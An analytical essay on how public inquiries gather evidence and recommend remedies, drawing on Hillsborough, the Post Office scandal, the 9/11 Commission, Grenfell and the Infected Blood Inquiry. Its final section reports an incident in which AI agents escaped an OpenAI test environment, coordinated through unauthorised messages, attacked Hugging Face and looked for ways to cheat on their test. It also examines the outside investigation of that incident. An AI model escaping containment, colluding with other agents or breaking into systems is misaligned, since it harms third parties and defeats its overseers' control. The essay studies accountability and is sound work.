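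In both cases, investigators were most easily misled when they relied on the accused institution, or on people sympathetic to it, to choose the evidence. South Yorkshire Police edited statements, West Midlands Police narrowed the investigation, and the Post Office decided what defendants and Second Sight could see. These actions kept the truth hidden, but they do not prove that independent evidence-gathering would have been enough to uncover it.

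### The duty of candour bill

The *Public Office (Accountability) Bill*, often called the Hillsborough Law, is meant to change how institutions behave towards any body that investigates them. Campaigners drafted an earlier version, which Burnham introduced as a backbencher, but it fell at the 2017 election. The Commons unanimously approved the current bill on 14 July 2026, after a delay over whether it should apply to the intelligence services. Lawless (2026), in *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*, reports that it will apply to them, with a secure process for sensitive information. The bill passed its second reading in the Lords on 1 September, and the latest text listed by UK Parliament is a Lords version dated 21 October.

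The Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) describe a duty with two stages. Authorities and officials would first have to tell an inquiry, without waiting to be asked, if their acts might be relevant or they held relevant information. They would then have to provide whatever information and assistance the inquiry directed, apart from material such as privileged legal advice. Failure to comply could be a crime. A separate offence would cover officials who intentionally or recklessly mislead the public, if they know or ought to know that their conduct is seriously improper.

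The duty would close the gap that ended the 2021 trial because it covers coroners' investigations and non-statutory inquiries set up by ministers. An officer in 1989 would have had a personal legal reason to refuse when a solicitor asked him to delete criticism of his commanders. Kathie Cashell, the IOPC's deputy head, seems too hopeful in suggesting that such a duty might have made the IOPC's own investigations unnecessary. Duckenfield told his lie within minutes, before any inquiry existed, and a legal duty would not by itself have corrected the first coroner's cut-off time or made West Midlands Police ask broader questions.

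The bill would also give bereaved families legal aid, whatever their income, at any inquest in which a public authority is an interested person. This addresses the problem faced by the 43 families who had to share a barrister. It follows a 2017 report by Bishop Jones, who found that public bodies spared no expense on lawyers while families often had none.

The duty would have done less for the subpostmasters in the early years. It would not apply to private prosecutions, and it would not cover a review that an organisation commissions for itself, as the Post Office did with Second Sight, unless ministers extend it by regulation. Lloyd Major rightly points out in *Hillsborough Law update* that officials also cannot disclose a record that nobody made, though he has a commercial interest in the point because he runs a company that sells incident-recording software.

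## How recommending remedies can distort the findings

Members of an inquiry can have every record they need and still misread them if they already have a solution in mind. Most inquiries have to think about solutions, because governments usually want to know what to change as well as what happened. Richard Posner, an American appeals judge, argued that the same body should not both investigate a failure and recommend remedies. His example was the 9/11 Commission, whose report on the attacks of September 11, 2001, he reviewed in 2004. He expanded his criticisms into a book, *Preventing Surprise Attacks*, the following year.

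*Intelligence reform is falling short*, Jim Hoagland's column in the Lawrence Journal-World, quotes Posner's central argument that combining an investigation of the attacks with recommendations for preventing future ones was "the same mistake as combining intelligence and policy". Posner reasoned that the solutions people believe they have "influence how the problem is understood and described".

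Governments try to keep intelligence analysts apart from the officials who make policy, because an analyst who knows that the president wants a war may sincerely read ambiguous photographs of a factory as evidence of weapons. Similarly, an investigator who already wants to merge two agencies will notice every message that failed to pass between them, and may give less weight to one that somebody received on time and ignored.

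This is one of at least four ways in which remedies can affect findings:

- Investigators who favour a particular remedy may describe the failure as the kind of problem that it would solve.
- They may soften their criticism so that the people who have to act on their proposals will accept them.
- They may later judge the success of their own proposals, or investigate a new failure that those proposals were supposed to prevent.
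- They may earn money from the remedy, or from the institution they are investigating.

An insider has described how the 9/11 Commission softened its criticism. Public records show that former investigators graded their own proposals and that banks hired their own reviewers. Posner's claim that a favoured remedy shapes the diagnosis is plausible but much harder to prove.

### Did the remedy shape the diagnosis?

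The Commission had five Republican and five Democratic members. Thomas Kean, a former Republican governor, chaired it, and Lee Hamilton, a former Democratic congressman, was his deputy. Its staff examined about 2.5 million documents and interviewed more than 1,200 witnesses, according to History News Network's *When Government Writes History*, an account by the historian Ernest May, the Commission's senior adviser. In July 2004 all ten members signed a report with eleven chapters of history and two of recommendations.

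They concluded that agencies had failed to share and act on information because nobody was in charge of following a case across the government. At hearings they regularly asked witnesses who the "quarterback" was. They proposed a national intelligence director to oversee all the agencies, and Congress created the post that December.

The diagnosis fits the remedy suspiciously well, since asking who the quarterback is probably presumes that the team needs one. The remedy was also much older than the attacks. The Congressional Research Service's *Proposals for Intelligence Reorganization, 1949-2004* describes a long series of such plans, and Warner and McDonald's *US Intelligence Community Reform Studies Since 1947* (2005) examines 14 earlier studies. The National Interest's *Unintelligent Design* argues that a proposal that predated the attacks was obviously not a response to the investigation's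 findings about them. That goes too far, because an old remedy may be the right one for a new failure, but the commissioners could have known of this one before they read the evidence.

May's account gives this some support. By mid-March 2003, he and the executive director, Philip Zelikow, had written a detailed outline of the report, with six short chapters of recommendations under headings such as "intelligence" and "homeland security". Kean received clearance to read the secret intelligence reports from before the attacks only around then. But the outline contained no proposals, so it shows only that May and Zelikow expected to recommend changes in those areas.

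An article in *The National Interest* diagnoses the failures differently. In the best-known cases, officials were slow to put names on watch lists. The article attributes this to people who did not use existing procedures carefully enough, or who had so many reports to read that they missed the important one. A new director would not have fixed either problem. The new director was in place by December 2009, when a man tried to blow up an airliner bound for Detroit, and critics again complained that nobody had put the available information together. A single attempted attack can't show that centralisation failed. Even if it did fail, the original diagnosis could still be right, because a good plan can be badly carried out. *The State of Intelligence Reform, 2009* found that the agencies had improved but remained "fundamentally unreformed", partly because of failures of leadership.

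The Commission's members did debate the facts first. Hamilton cared more about the recommendations than the history, but he saw that arguing over what had happened might at least delay a split along party lines. The drafters cut interpretive language, including adjectives and adverbs, and sent each draft to every staff member with the required clearance.

Falkenrath (2004), a former White House official, provides better evidence against Posner, although he meant it as a criticism of the Commission. His paper, *The 9/11 Commission Report*, praised the first nine chapters of the Commission's report but argued that the recommendations did not follow from its analysis of events. If the commissioners had distorted the history to suit their remedy, the two should have fitted together better. Posner's argument may still apply to the step between the history and the remedy, where the commissioners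 concluded from many separate mistakes that nobody was in charge.

Other readers found support for different remedies in the same history. *Not Worth a Blue Ribbon*, in the Washington Examiner, treated the failure to strike al-Qaeda first as its underlying theme. Posner's *Remaking Domestic Intelligence* (2005) used it to argue that the FBI had performed worse than any other agency and that the country needed a separate domestic intelligence service, an idea the Commission had rejected. A history written to justify centralisation would probably have been less useful for either argument. These readings also suggest that Posner was right that a favoured remedy affects how people see a problem, and that his own view was affected in the same way.

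Zelikow (2012), in *The Evolution of Intelligence Reform, 2002–2004*, says the basic issues were how much centralised managerial authority the agencies needed and where in government to put it. These were real choices, so the Commission did not simply adopt a ready-made plan. But someone who starts from these questions has already assumed the problem is mainly one of authority. A researcher would need the working drafts to see whether the diagnosis changed after the commissioners agreed on the remedy.

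### Softening criticism

May thought the report was "probably too balanced". He had helped to write it, which makes him a more credible critic than most of the Commission's opponents.

By May's account, the commissioners criticized institutions and procedures more harshly than Presidents Clinton and Bush and their close advisers. The report did not explain how little influence Clinton had over his security agencies, though he and the FBI director were not on speaking terms. Richard Clarke, who had worked on counterterrorism for both presidents, had publicly accused the Bush administration of treating terrorism as important but not urgent. May thought this was plainly true of both administrations, but the drafters took care not to endorse the accusation. The commissioners also decided that American foreign policy was too controversial to discuss except in recommendations about the future,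 so they barely examined whether it had helped to provoke the attacks.

He gives two main reasons. All ten commissioners had to accept every word. Many of the staff had also worked for the agencies under investigation, and some expected to go back, so they added praise to offset criticism. The staff's loyalties would have caused this problem even if the Commission had recommended nothing.

The need for unanimity is more closely connected to the recommendations, because Congress was more likely to act on proposals that both parties supported. *Reading Richard Posner's Preventing Surprise Attacks* (Anderson, 2005) quotes a passage in which Posner blamed a "misguided quest for unanimity", along with a publicity campaign timed for the 2004 election. But unanimity also made the history more believable, and Kean wanted people to still trust it in fifty years. So May's account is good evidence that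 the Commission softened its criticism, but it does not show how much of the softening was meant to help the proposals.

In *Uncertain Shield*, a review of a later book by Judge Posner, Moskowitz (2006) writes that Posner suspected the commissioners of blaming the intelligence agencies to avoid looking harder at either party's record in government. If he was right, softening the criticism would also have distorted the commission's account of what went wrong. Commissioners who cannot agree to blame a president may find it easier to agree that the agencies were badly organised.

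A similar concern came up in Britain in April 2025, when the House of Lords debated its committee's report on statutory inquiries. The committee wanted civil servants to help chairs write recommendations that governments could carry out. Lord Bichard, formerly the top civil servant in the education department, objected that necessary changes do not always look practicable at the time. He warned that chairs might feel pressure to make recommendations "convenient to ministers, officials or even the Cabinet Office" (Allott, 2025, *Lord Bichard*).

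Bichard described a danger but gave no example of a chair who had given in to it. He was talking about recommendations, but the same pressure could affect findings. Suppose a chair learns that a department will pay for training but not for more inspectors. She may then recommend training, and give more space in her report to the inspectors' poor skills than to the shortage of inspectors.

### Judging one's own proposals

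After the Commission closed, its ten members set up a private group to press for their 41 recommendations. In December 2005 they published a one-page report card that gave the government a letter grade for each one. Most of the grades were mediocre or failing.

Falkenrath (2005), in *9/11 Commission*, asked whether the former commissioners were grading the government's "genuine progress, or merely its fealty to their recommendations". For example, they gave a B for the new intelligence director and the National Counterterrorism Center, although the center's former director had just written that he feared the reforms were making the country less safe. The former commissioners were now private citizens who could no longer read secret files or take sworn testimony, and they published no analysis to support the grades.

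Falkenrath had an interest too, because he had served in the administration that received the grades. He agreed with the former commissioners on several points, such as the government's failure to check domestic air passengers against the combined terrorist watch list. But his main objection holds. A government that faithfully carries out a bad recommendation gets a good grade, so readers could not tell from the report card whether the advice was wrong.

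People can change their minds about their own advice. Posner notes that by June 2005 at least one commissioner had suggested reconsidering a separate domestic intelligence agency because the FBI's progress was slow. By then the former commissioners also had no official role, so their grades could not alter any inquiry's findings.

This distortion would matter more if the same people investigated the next failure. An investigator who had recommended better pilot training after one crash would have a reason to blame the next one on an airline that ignored the advice, and might be slower to notice that the training had made no difference. This danger is plausible for any permanent board but not inevitable. The NTSB revised its own finding on Flight 585, though that finding was about the cause of the crash, not the value of the board's advice.

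### The Independent Foreclosure Review

The clearest financial conflict arose in an American review of home repossessions. In 2011 and 2012 two banking regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Reserve, signed consent orders with 16 mortgage servicers, the companies that collect payments and handle foreclosures. *Foreclosure Review* (2014), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, explains that the orders required the servicers to hire consultants to look for errors in their foreclosure files. The orders also required the servicers to put right any harm to borrowers.

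The consultants therefore worked for the companies whose mistakes they were looking for, and every harmful error they found could cost their client money. They had a reason to be lenient if they hoped for more work from the same bank, and a reason to prolong the review if they charged for their time, though neither would have helped the borrowers.

According to GAO, about 4.3 million people who had been in foreclosure in 2009 and 2010 were eligible, and by December 2012 the consultants had scheduled more than 800,000 loans for review. The consultants had to apply different state laws, federal rules and the servicers' own loan modification schemes. Some reported having to answer as many as 16,000 test questions, according to Mondaq's *GAO Releases Report on Independent Foreclosure Review*. The regulators also repeatedly extended the deadline for borrowers to request a review.

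In January 2013 the regulators let 11 of the 14 servicers then under review stop checking their files. All but one of the others later stopped too. The servicers that stopped agreed to pay $3.9 billion in cash to about 4.4 million borrowers, an average of under $900 each, and to provide another $6 billion in help such as loan modifications. The regulators wanted to compensate people sooner, and DS News reports that they also cited rising costs.

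GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2013) concluded, according to a summary by the law firm Goodwin Procter, that the complexity of the foreclosure review process and the regulators' limited guidance and monitoring might have prevented the process from achieving its goals. GAO recommended better oversight of how consultants chose their samples, and central checks that they were all applying the same standards. These faults would have caused serious problems even if the consultants had been completely independent.

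The conflict of interest is clear, but these criticisms do not establish that it changed the consultants' findings. The way the review ended made it harder to find out whether it had. The new payments did not depend on whether a borrower had suffered financial harm. This got money to people faster, but it removed the main reason to complete the investigation, and for most borrowers nobody finished working out what the servicers had done.

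Second Sight's work on Horizon shows that a paid investigator can still report findings its client doesn't want, at least until the client ends the contract. An investigator who relies on an AI lab for access may face similar pressure even if the lab pays nothing.

A firm could also profit from the remedy by blaming a failure on weak controls and then selling its client better ones. The foreclosure review is not an example, because the consultants gained nothing from the payments that replaced their work. The incentive is obvious, but that does not show how often it affects investigators' conclusions.

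### Why investigators should recommend anyway

People who have spent a year or more studying a failure know things about it that others don't. The Commission's staff learned that warnings about an attack inside the United States had been lost among many more about possible attacks abroad. An army general told them that documents on al-Qaeda travelled in a sealed red package that many senior officers did not have clearance to open. That is a specific problem to fix, and a reformer who didn't know about it might propose sending senior officers more intelligence, which wouldn't help those without clearance to read it.

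Writing recommendations can also improve the findings. An investigator who blames an accident on a missing inspection is also claiming that an inspection would probably have prevented it. Having to propose a remedy makes her check that claim. Falkenrath complained that the Commission described failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management without explaining how different policies could have stopped the attacks. Thinking more carefully about remedies might have exposed this weakness before publication.

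Another argument is that governments can easily ignore a report that makes no recommendations. Falkenrath credits the Commission with prompting action in several areas when little else was getting done in Washington. But recommendations don't guarantee action. Shelby (2002), then a senator on the earlier congressional inquiry into the attacks, described the road to intelligence reform in *September 11 and the Imperative of Reform* as "littered with the carcasses of forgotten studies and ignored reports". Many of those studies had contained proposals too. The Commission was more successful partly because of its unanimous report, a publicity campaign, an election and the support of the victims' families.

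Britain has the same problem. Lord Norton told the Lords that nobody can ensure that a government acts on an inquiry's recommendations, and that the inquiry can't complain because it no longer exists. The government has promised a public record of recommendations and its responses to them. Campaigners could at least use this record to check the government's response to each recommendation, which would be difficult if an inquiry had published only findings.

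Victims often want change as much as an explanation. Posner objected that losing a relative did not qualify anyone to say how the death might have been prevented, and he criticised the Commission for calling the families its partners. He had a point about the design of intelligence agencies, but he undervalued what the families did for the investigation. Their pressure forced Congress and the president to create the Commission. They also demanded that its first chairman, Henry Kissinger, name his consulting firm's clients, and he stepped down. That protected the findings from a possible conflict of interest before the work began.

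The case for letting investigators recommend remedies is strongest when the remedy follows directly from the facts, such as replacing a faulty rudder part or changing who may open a red package. Reorganising a system of government agencies also requires knowledge of how such reforms have worked elsewhere. The Hoover Institution's (2005) summary of Posner's book says that the 9/11 Commission neglected research on organisations and the experience of foreign countries. The Jamestown Foundation's *The 9/11 Commission Report*, by a former CIA officer, calls most of the 41 recommendations sound but says that some changed relationships between offices more than anything of substance.

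If investigators don't recommend remedies, someone else still has to write the larger proposals. Moskowitz, a former intelligence manager writing in the CIA's own journal, suggested that the Commission might have done better to stick to the facts and let the administration and the agencies work out the changes. He thought national attention would have forced them to produce meaningful reforms. This seems optimistic, since the Congressional Research Service found that major plans had rarely come from within the intelligence agencies, because their nominal head had limited authority and the Departments of State and Defense had a great deal of influence. Without the investigators' recommendations, the proposals would be left to officials who had even more reason to protect their own agencies.

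## Ways of separating findings from recommendations

Moskowitz thought the 9/11 Commission should have reported the facts and made no recommendations. Few inquiries go that far. More often, an inquiry produces both findings and recommendations but does so at different times or with different staff, or it leaves the final decision to someone else. Each arrangement addresses only some of the four distortions described above.

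### Separate phases

In May 2000 bacteria from farm manure got into the drinking water of Walkerton, a small town in Ontario. Seven people died and more than 2,000 fell ill. The province asked a judge, Dennis O'Connor, to find out what had happened and to recommend how to keep drinking water safe across Ontario. He split the Walkerton Inquiry into two parts. In Part 1, on the causes, he heard 114 witnesses over nine months, including two former environment ministers and the Premier. Part 2 covered water policy, much of which had little to do with events in the town.

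O'Connor did not expect to accuse anyone of misconduct in Part 2, so he could use a less formal procedure. According to the Walkerton Inquiry's account of its process, a panel of seven academics and practitioners helped him choose topics and writers for 25 research papers. He told the writers to describe the options and compare what other places did, but not to conclude what Ontario should do. Two American water experts with no stake in the Ontario system toured 27 facilities. O'Connor also admitted 36 interested parties, including farmers' groups, unions, a private water company and the provincial government. They could propose recommendations at public hearings and rebut one another's proposals.

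Splitting the inquiry into two parts partly answers Posner's objection that a favoured remedy shapes the diagnosis. The parts had largely separate staff, and O'Connor published his findings on the causes in January 2002, four months before the policy report, so readers could judge them without the 93 policy recommendations that followed. But he wrote both reports, and he had completed the Part 2 process before the Part 1 report came out. If he already favoured a remedy by then, the split could not prevent that from influencing his account of the causes.

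O'Connor's last budget estimate was about C$9.5 million, and he thought the two parts had cost roughly the same. Running them at the same time meant paying two teams, but he believed running them one after the other would probably have cost more. His first policy recommendation, according to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Walkerton Inquiry Commission advocates watershed protection planning*, was to plan water protection by watershed. Ontario legislated for this in 2006, so the split did not stop the province from using his advice. Without a combined inquiry for comparison, it is impossible to say whether the split made the findings more accurate.

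The Grenfell Tower Inquiry, which investigated the June 2017 fire that killed 72 people in a London tower block, divided its work differently. Phase 1 covered the night of the fire, and its report was published in October 2019. Phase 2 covered how the building came to have combustible cladding, and its report was published in September 2024. The chair, Sir Martin Moore-Bick, made recommendations in both reports because people in other towers needed advice on how to escape a fire before the second was finished.

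Sir Brian Langstaff, who chaired the Infected Blood Inquiry, defended early recommendations of this kind in the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). He thought that if public safety is at risk, a chair should make them as soon as the facts are clear enough. He also warned that interim reports take time, since each needs its own consultation and warning letters.

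Early recommendations also give the chair a position to defend. If Phase 2 had uncovered evidence against a Phase 1 proposal, Moore-Bick would have had to admit his own mistake. The order of the phases also affected who took the blame, because he criticised the London Fire Brigade almost five years before he reported on the companies that had made and sold the cladding.

Reporting early did not guarantee early action either. The Phase 1 report recommended personal evacuation plans for residents who would struggle to escape unaided. In May 2025 MPs were still asking the government to secure funding for these plans, according to Inside Housing's *MPs call for independent oversight to ensure Grenfell Inquiry recommendations are implemented*.

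Langstaff himself recommended a remedy before publishing his full findings. His inquiry examined how contaminated blood and blood products used in NHS treatment had infected thousands of people with HIV and hepatitis, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s. In July 2022 he recommended interim payments of £100,000 because some of those infected did not have long to live. The government agreed within three weeks. He published his full recommendations on compensation in April 2023, 13 months before his main report.

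A chair who has already told the government to compensate people will find it hard to conclude later that nobody did anything wrong. That risk was small here, because the government had accepted the moral case for compensation in December 2022. But recommending compensation before the final report gave ministers an excuse for delay. They kept saying they could not respond fully until they had seen the report.

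### Separate people

An inquiry can also bring in specialists to advise on remedies. The Infected Blood Inquiry's *Inquiry Milestones* (2026) records that the inquiry appointed expert groups in February 2019 on subjects such as hepatitis, medical ethics, statistics and public administration. The groups gave evidence between 2020 and 2022. Jenni Richards, counsel to the inquiry, told the MPs that it had also asked participants for submissions solely on recommendations, and then commissioned evidence and held hearings on them.

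This is a good answer to the complaint that the 9/11 Commission neglected research on how organisations work. It also exposes lobbying, since a department that dislikes a proposal has to object where others can reply. It is less useful against a biased diagnosis, because the chair still writes both the findings and the recommendations. The experts may also favour particular remedies, and the additional hearings lengthen an inquiry that has already lasted years.

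The government went further and twice gave the design of the compensation to other people. In 2021, while Langstaff was still taking evidence, it appointed a lawyer, Sir Robert Francis, to study how a scheme might work. Francis delivered his study in March 2022. According to the Infected Blood Inquiry's *Additional Report on Compensation* (2025), ministers had promised to publish a response but then decided to wait for Langstaff. Having two bodies work on the same remedy let the government put off answering one until the other had finished.

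In December 2023 ministers said they were appointing a group of clinical, legal and social care experts to advise on compensation for infected blood, which Sir Jonathan Montgomery chaired. Its members had not conducted the Infected Blood Inquiry, so they had no findings of their own to protect. But Sir Brian Langstaff, the inquiry's chair, told MPs that the government had not allowed the experts direct contact with the people infected or their families. The day after his report appeared in May 2024, the government announced a detailed compensation scheme. It excluded people who had caught HIV before 1982, which Langstaff later called "both illogical and unjust".

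Langstaff believes involving the people affected would probably have avoided most or all of the scheme's problems. If he is right, the fault lay in the restriction on the experts rather than in the use of a separate group. An independent group that could question patients about draft rules might have worked well, though it would still have needed time to learn what the inquiry team already knew.

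### Separate powers

In most cases, someone else decides whether to accept an investigator's recommendations. Solicitors Journal's *Public inquiries why recommendations too often go unheeded* cites Ireton, who explains that recommendations are deliberately not binding so that elected officials remain responsible for decisions. In November 2025, a minister who was asked about a legal duty to implement recommendations likewise replied that the government decides which ones it accepts (Parallel Parliament, *Government*, 2025).

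When recommendations are not binding, the government can reject a bad one. For example, Moore-Bick's Phase 2 report proposed a single construction regulator whose duties would include testing and certifying products. The government agreed to create the regulator but would not give it those tasks, arguing that they would create "a new conflict of interest". The objection is serious because a regulator that had certified a dangerous product might later have to investigate its own decision. If the recommendation had been binding, the government would have had to create the conflict anyway.

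But the government may be at fault, so it should at least have to explain its decisions. In the United States, the transportation secretary must answer the NTSB's recommendations in writing within 90 days. The *Inquiries Act 2005* contains no such duty. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* describes a voluntary substitute, in which the inquiry asks institutions to publish their plans within six months and writes to those that have not. This takes little effort, but the inquiry can send letters only while it remains open.

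Nor does leaving the decision to ministers correct findings that a favoured remedy has already distorted, because they receive both in the same report.

### The chair who stayed

Langstaff kept his inquiry open after publishing his main report in May 2024. From that autumn, he received a growing number of distressed letters about how slowly and unfairly the compensation scheme was working. He held two more days of hearings in May 2025, questioned the minister and the compensation authority, and published another report of about 200 pages that July. It made 26 points, by Haemophilia Scotland's count, on matters such as the 1982 cut-off and the evidence claimants had to produce. The inquiry closed on 31 March 2026.

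The practical case for doing this was strong. People were dying before they received any money, and no parliamentary committee had yet taken on following up Langstaff's recommendations. He also knew the subject and had legal powers, so he did not have to start again. He told the MPs that the government had accepted all of his new recommendations, though some only as matters for consultation. One MP disputed this, saying the compensation authority had not accepted some of his points in practice.

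The objection to Langstaff's 2025 work is that he was judging the government's response to his own proposals. He and Richards both told the MPs that a chair should not police recommendations. They said the 2025 work was more fact-finding, because the terms of reference covered "the nature, adequacy and timeliness" of the government's response. This explains why he was legally allowed to do it, but it does not remove the conflict of interest. In 2024 he had written that people should be involved in decisions that affect them, and in 2025 he concluded that ignoring this principle had caused most of the trouble. He may well be right, but because he had already argued for the principle, he was less likely than someone else to conclude that it made little difference.

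In his favour, he tested the government's case at public hearings and set out his reasoning, which the 9/11 commissioners had not done when they graded the response to their own proposals. He credited ministers with major steps and said it would be unfair to call the whole scheme a failure. Much of the report also concerns specific rules, so readers can check his arguments without trusting his judgement about consultation.

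Lord Bichard would keep chairs involved, but not as campaigners. His own inquiry examined how a man with a history of sexual allegations against him had become a caretaker at a school in Soham, where he murdered two girls in 2002. Bichard recommended that the inquiry reconvene after six months and that the government report to Parliament at the same time. He doubts that Britain would otherwise have its scheme for vetting people who work with children, or a national police intelligence system. He is assessing his own method, and public outrage over the murders must have helped. Still, a single follow-up on a fixed date seems a reasonable compromise, because it uses the chair's knowledge without making the chair a permanent judge of the results.

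### Who else could check

In 2024 the House of Lords Statutory Inquiries Committee proposed a joint committee of both Houses of Parliament, the Public Inquiries Committee. The UK Government's response sets out the proposal in full. The new committee would monitor accepted recommendations by questioning ministers and officials, and publish a tracker, perhaps with traffic-light grades. It would also examine the government's formal responses and look for failures that recur across inquiries.

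The government answered in February 2025 that this was "for Parliament". That is constitutionally correct, since Parliament sets up its own committees, but it let ministers avoid saying whether they supported the idea. In December, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from The Rt Hon Sir Alan Campbell MP* (2025), they told committee chairs that Parliament was "well-placed to review and decide" how to improve scrutiny.

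Langstaff had recommended using an existing Commons committee, the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee. It agreed to consider the role, which was one of his reasons for closing the inquiry. It was still taking evidence on 3 November 2026, according to its list of past events. Other people prefer different arrangements:

| Who would check | Supporters | Advantage | Weakness |
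|---|---|---|---|
| A new joint committee | Lords committee | Can compare many inquiries | Far removed from each subject, in Bichard's view |
| The existing Commons committee | Langstaff | Can start now and call ministers to account | May need outside help to know whether a change has really happened |
| The Commons committee for each subject | Bichard, if reporting is mandatory | Already knows the subject | May miss problems common to several departments |
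| An independent national body | INQUEST and the Commons housing committee | Outside party politics | Cannot call ministers to account as Parliament can |

The housing committee wanted an independent body in place before the tenth anniversary of the Grenfell fire, in June 2027. Inside Housing's *MP steps up pressure on government to bring in independent oversight* reported that the government did not commit itself and pointed to its new online record of recommendations. Richards thought a national body could do useful work alongside a parliamentary committee. That arrangement seems better, because full-time staff could find out whether a hospital had changed its practice, and MPs could then question the minister about it.

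Scotland already has something closer to this for infected blood. Langstaff described a group, set up by the Scottish Government, that meets monthly and publishes its minutes. It includes the officials carrying out the recommendations and representatives of the people infected. The representatives can contradict an official who claims that a change has taken place. Langstaff wished England had learned more from the group.

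### What the numbers leave out

The Institute for Government counted 3,175 recommendations between 1990 and 2024, but there is no matching count of those that governments carried out. The Lords committee, quoted in Local Government Lawyer, complained that there was "no systematic means of monitoring implementation". Select committees could have monitored it, but a member of the Lords committee told the House in April 2025 that they had reviewed implementation for only six of 68 inquiries since 1990.

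Even for a small set of recommendations, it is hard to establish how many have been implemented. An earlier Lords committee made 33 recommendations about inquiries in 2014, and the government accepted 19. QEB Hollis Whiteman's *The future of public inquiries* says that the government had implemented none of the 19 a decade later. 2 Hare Court says only that most of the accepted ones were outstanding, while the government claimed to have already carried out two of the 2014 proposals. The new online record should make such disputes easier to settle, but it began with only two inquiries, infected blood and the second phase of Grenfell. Langstaff said the record contained less detail about his infected blood inquiry than ministers had given Parliament.

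A complete record would still not show whether the recommendations were any good. Suppose an inquiry into a factory explosion recommends nine training courses and a new valve. If the company runs the courses but keeps the old valve, it has implemented 90% of the recommendations, but the factory may be no safer. The label "accepted" can be equally misleading. The government says it accepted all 58 of the Grenfell Phase 2 recommendations, although it refused to give the new regulator one of the main duties the inquiry had proposed.

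Chairs could also raise their adoption rates by asking for less. If people judged inquiries by the share of proposals that governments adopted, a chair would have a reason to recommend what the department already planned to do. Bichard warned about this pressure. A low rate is just as ambiguous, because ministers may have ignored good advice or correctly rejected bad advice.

An example from Langstaff shows how hard these explanations are to separate. About 50 years ago, an inquiry into Ely Hospital recommended a change of culture, and almost every healthcare inquiry since has repeated the recommendation. He takes this as a reason to keep pressing the government. But the repetition may also mean that "change the culture" is a poor recommendation, because it does not tell a hospital manager what to do differently.

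Judging a recommendation means checking whether it had the effect the inquiry expected. Whether the disaster happens again is a weak test, because a town can go decades without contaminated water whether or not its province plans by watershed. Measuring something that changes sooner is more useful. For example, the Infected Blood Inquiry recommended wider use of tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding during surgery. Hospitals can compare how many transfusions similar patients need with and without the drug, and learn whether the advice works in addition to whether anyone followed it.

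## How AI labs have been examined so far

Outsiders who examine AI labs are still trying to establish the facts, which Langstaff had spent years doing with legal powers before he followed up his own recommendations. A lab holds nearly all the records of what its systems did and what its managers knew, and no government appears to have set up a public inquiry into a failure at an AI lab. Instead, labs have invited researchers in, legislators have written letters, regulators have issued subpoenas, and opponents have sued.

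### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another had been exchanging messages, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

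Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, give the fullest outside account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that studies AI companies' models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July. These were the main terms:

- The team would work at OpenAI's offices for two days. OpenAI later invited them back twice, which made six days in all.
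- They would answer seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the other one.
- OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July.
- The team would not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation or its plans for preventing a repeat.
- The team could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the published report.
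- METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the evidence.

We know all this because the team published it. Like Second Sight at the Post Office, the team had no legal powers and depended on what the organisation it was investigating was willing to hand over.

### How much of the record they saw

The team could not search OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask for data. They received about 80 transcripts on the first visit and about 200 more later. Each transcript records what an agent did and the reasoning it wrote down as it worked. The team got the full collection of the agents' messages only late on the last day. In their first draft, they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions.

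On the second visit, the team tested how complete the transcripts were by taking a random sample of the agents' messages and looking for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the team back and supplied many more, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts. This time the team took 100 messages, traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them, and found a likely author for six more.

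This check is the best feature of the investigation. A random sample can show investigators how much material is missing even when they don't know what that material contains. The NTSB had no comparable way to discover that Boeing had a study it hadn't handed over. But the check worked here because each message left a trace in two places, so it could miss a conversation between two executives that left no trace.

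OpenAI deserves credit for repeating the test and acting on an unflattering result. On 3 August the team had proposed collecting a wider set of data, but OpenAI had preferred to continue with the data they had because assembling the rest would take too long. Nobody could have forced OpenAI to change its mind. If it had held the team to the original two days, the public would have received a report based on less than a third of the relevant activity.

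For the period before 7 July, the team saw one transcript and relied mostly on OpenAI's word. OpenAI told them that it had erased the agents' earlier messages on 6 July, when it replaced the affected system, and that the team was not missing any critical steps from the days before that.

They also had no access to the main model, an internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented the team from rerunning the model under slightly different conditions to see what had set off the behaviour.

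### Questions about the agents, not the managers

The seven questions were the investigation's terms of reference. They covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed to their behaviour. None was about what anyone at OpenAI had known or decided.

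According to the team's own chronology, the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal system on 4 July. OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day and paused some tests, then approved a restart on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face began four days later. Holmes or Sir Wyn Williams would have wanted to know who approved the restart, what that person had learned from the outage, and whether anyone had objected. OpenAI has also said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. As MeriTalk points out, the investigation did not determine when the company learned of this.

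The question OpenAI added, about the test, was fair, and the answer was useful. The test's designers estimated that 30–40% of its target programs could not be broken into by the method the agents had been told to use, which gave many agents a reason to look for ways to cheat. But the test came from outside OpenAI, so this was also the only question that could put part of the blame on someone else. The list would have been more balanced with a question about OpenAI's decision to run tens of thousands of agents on the test at once.

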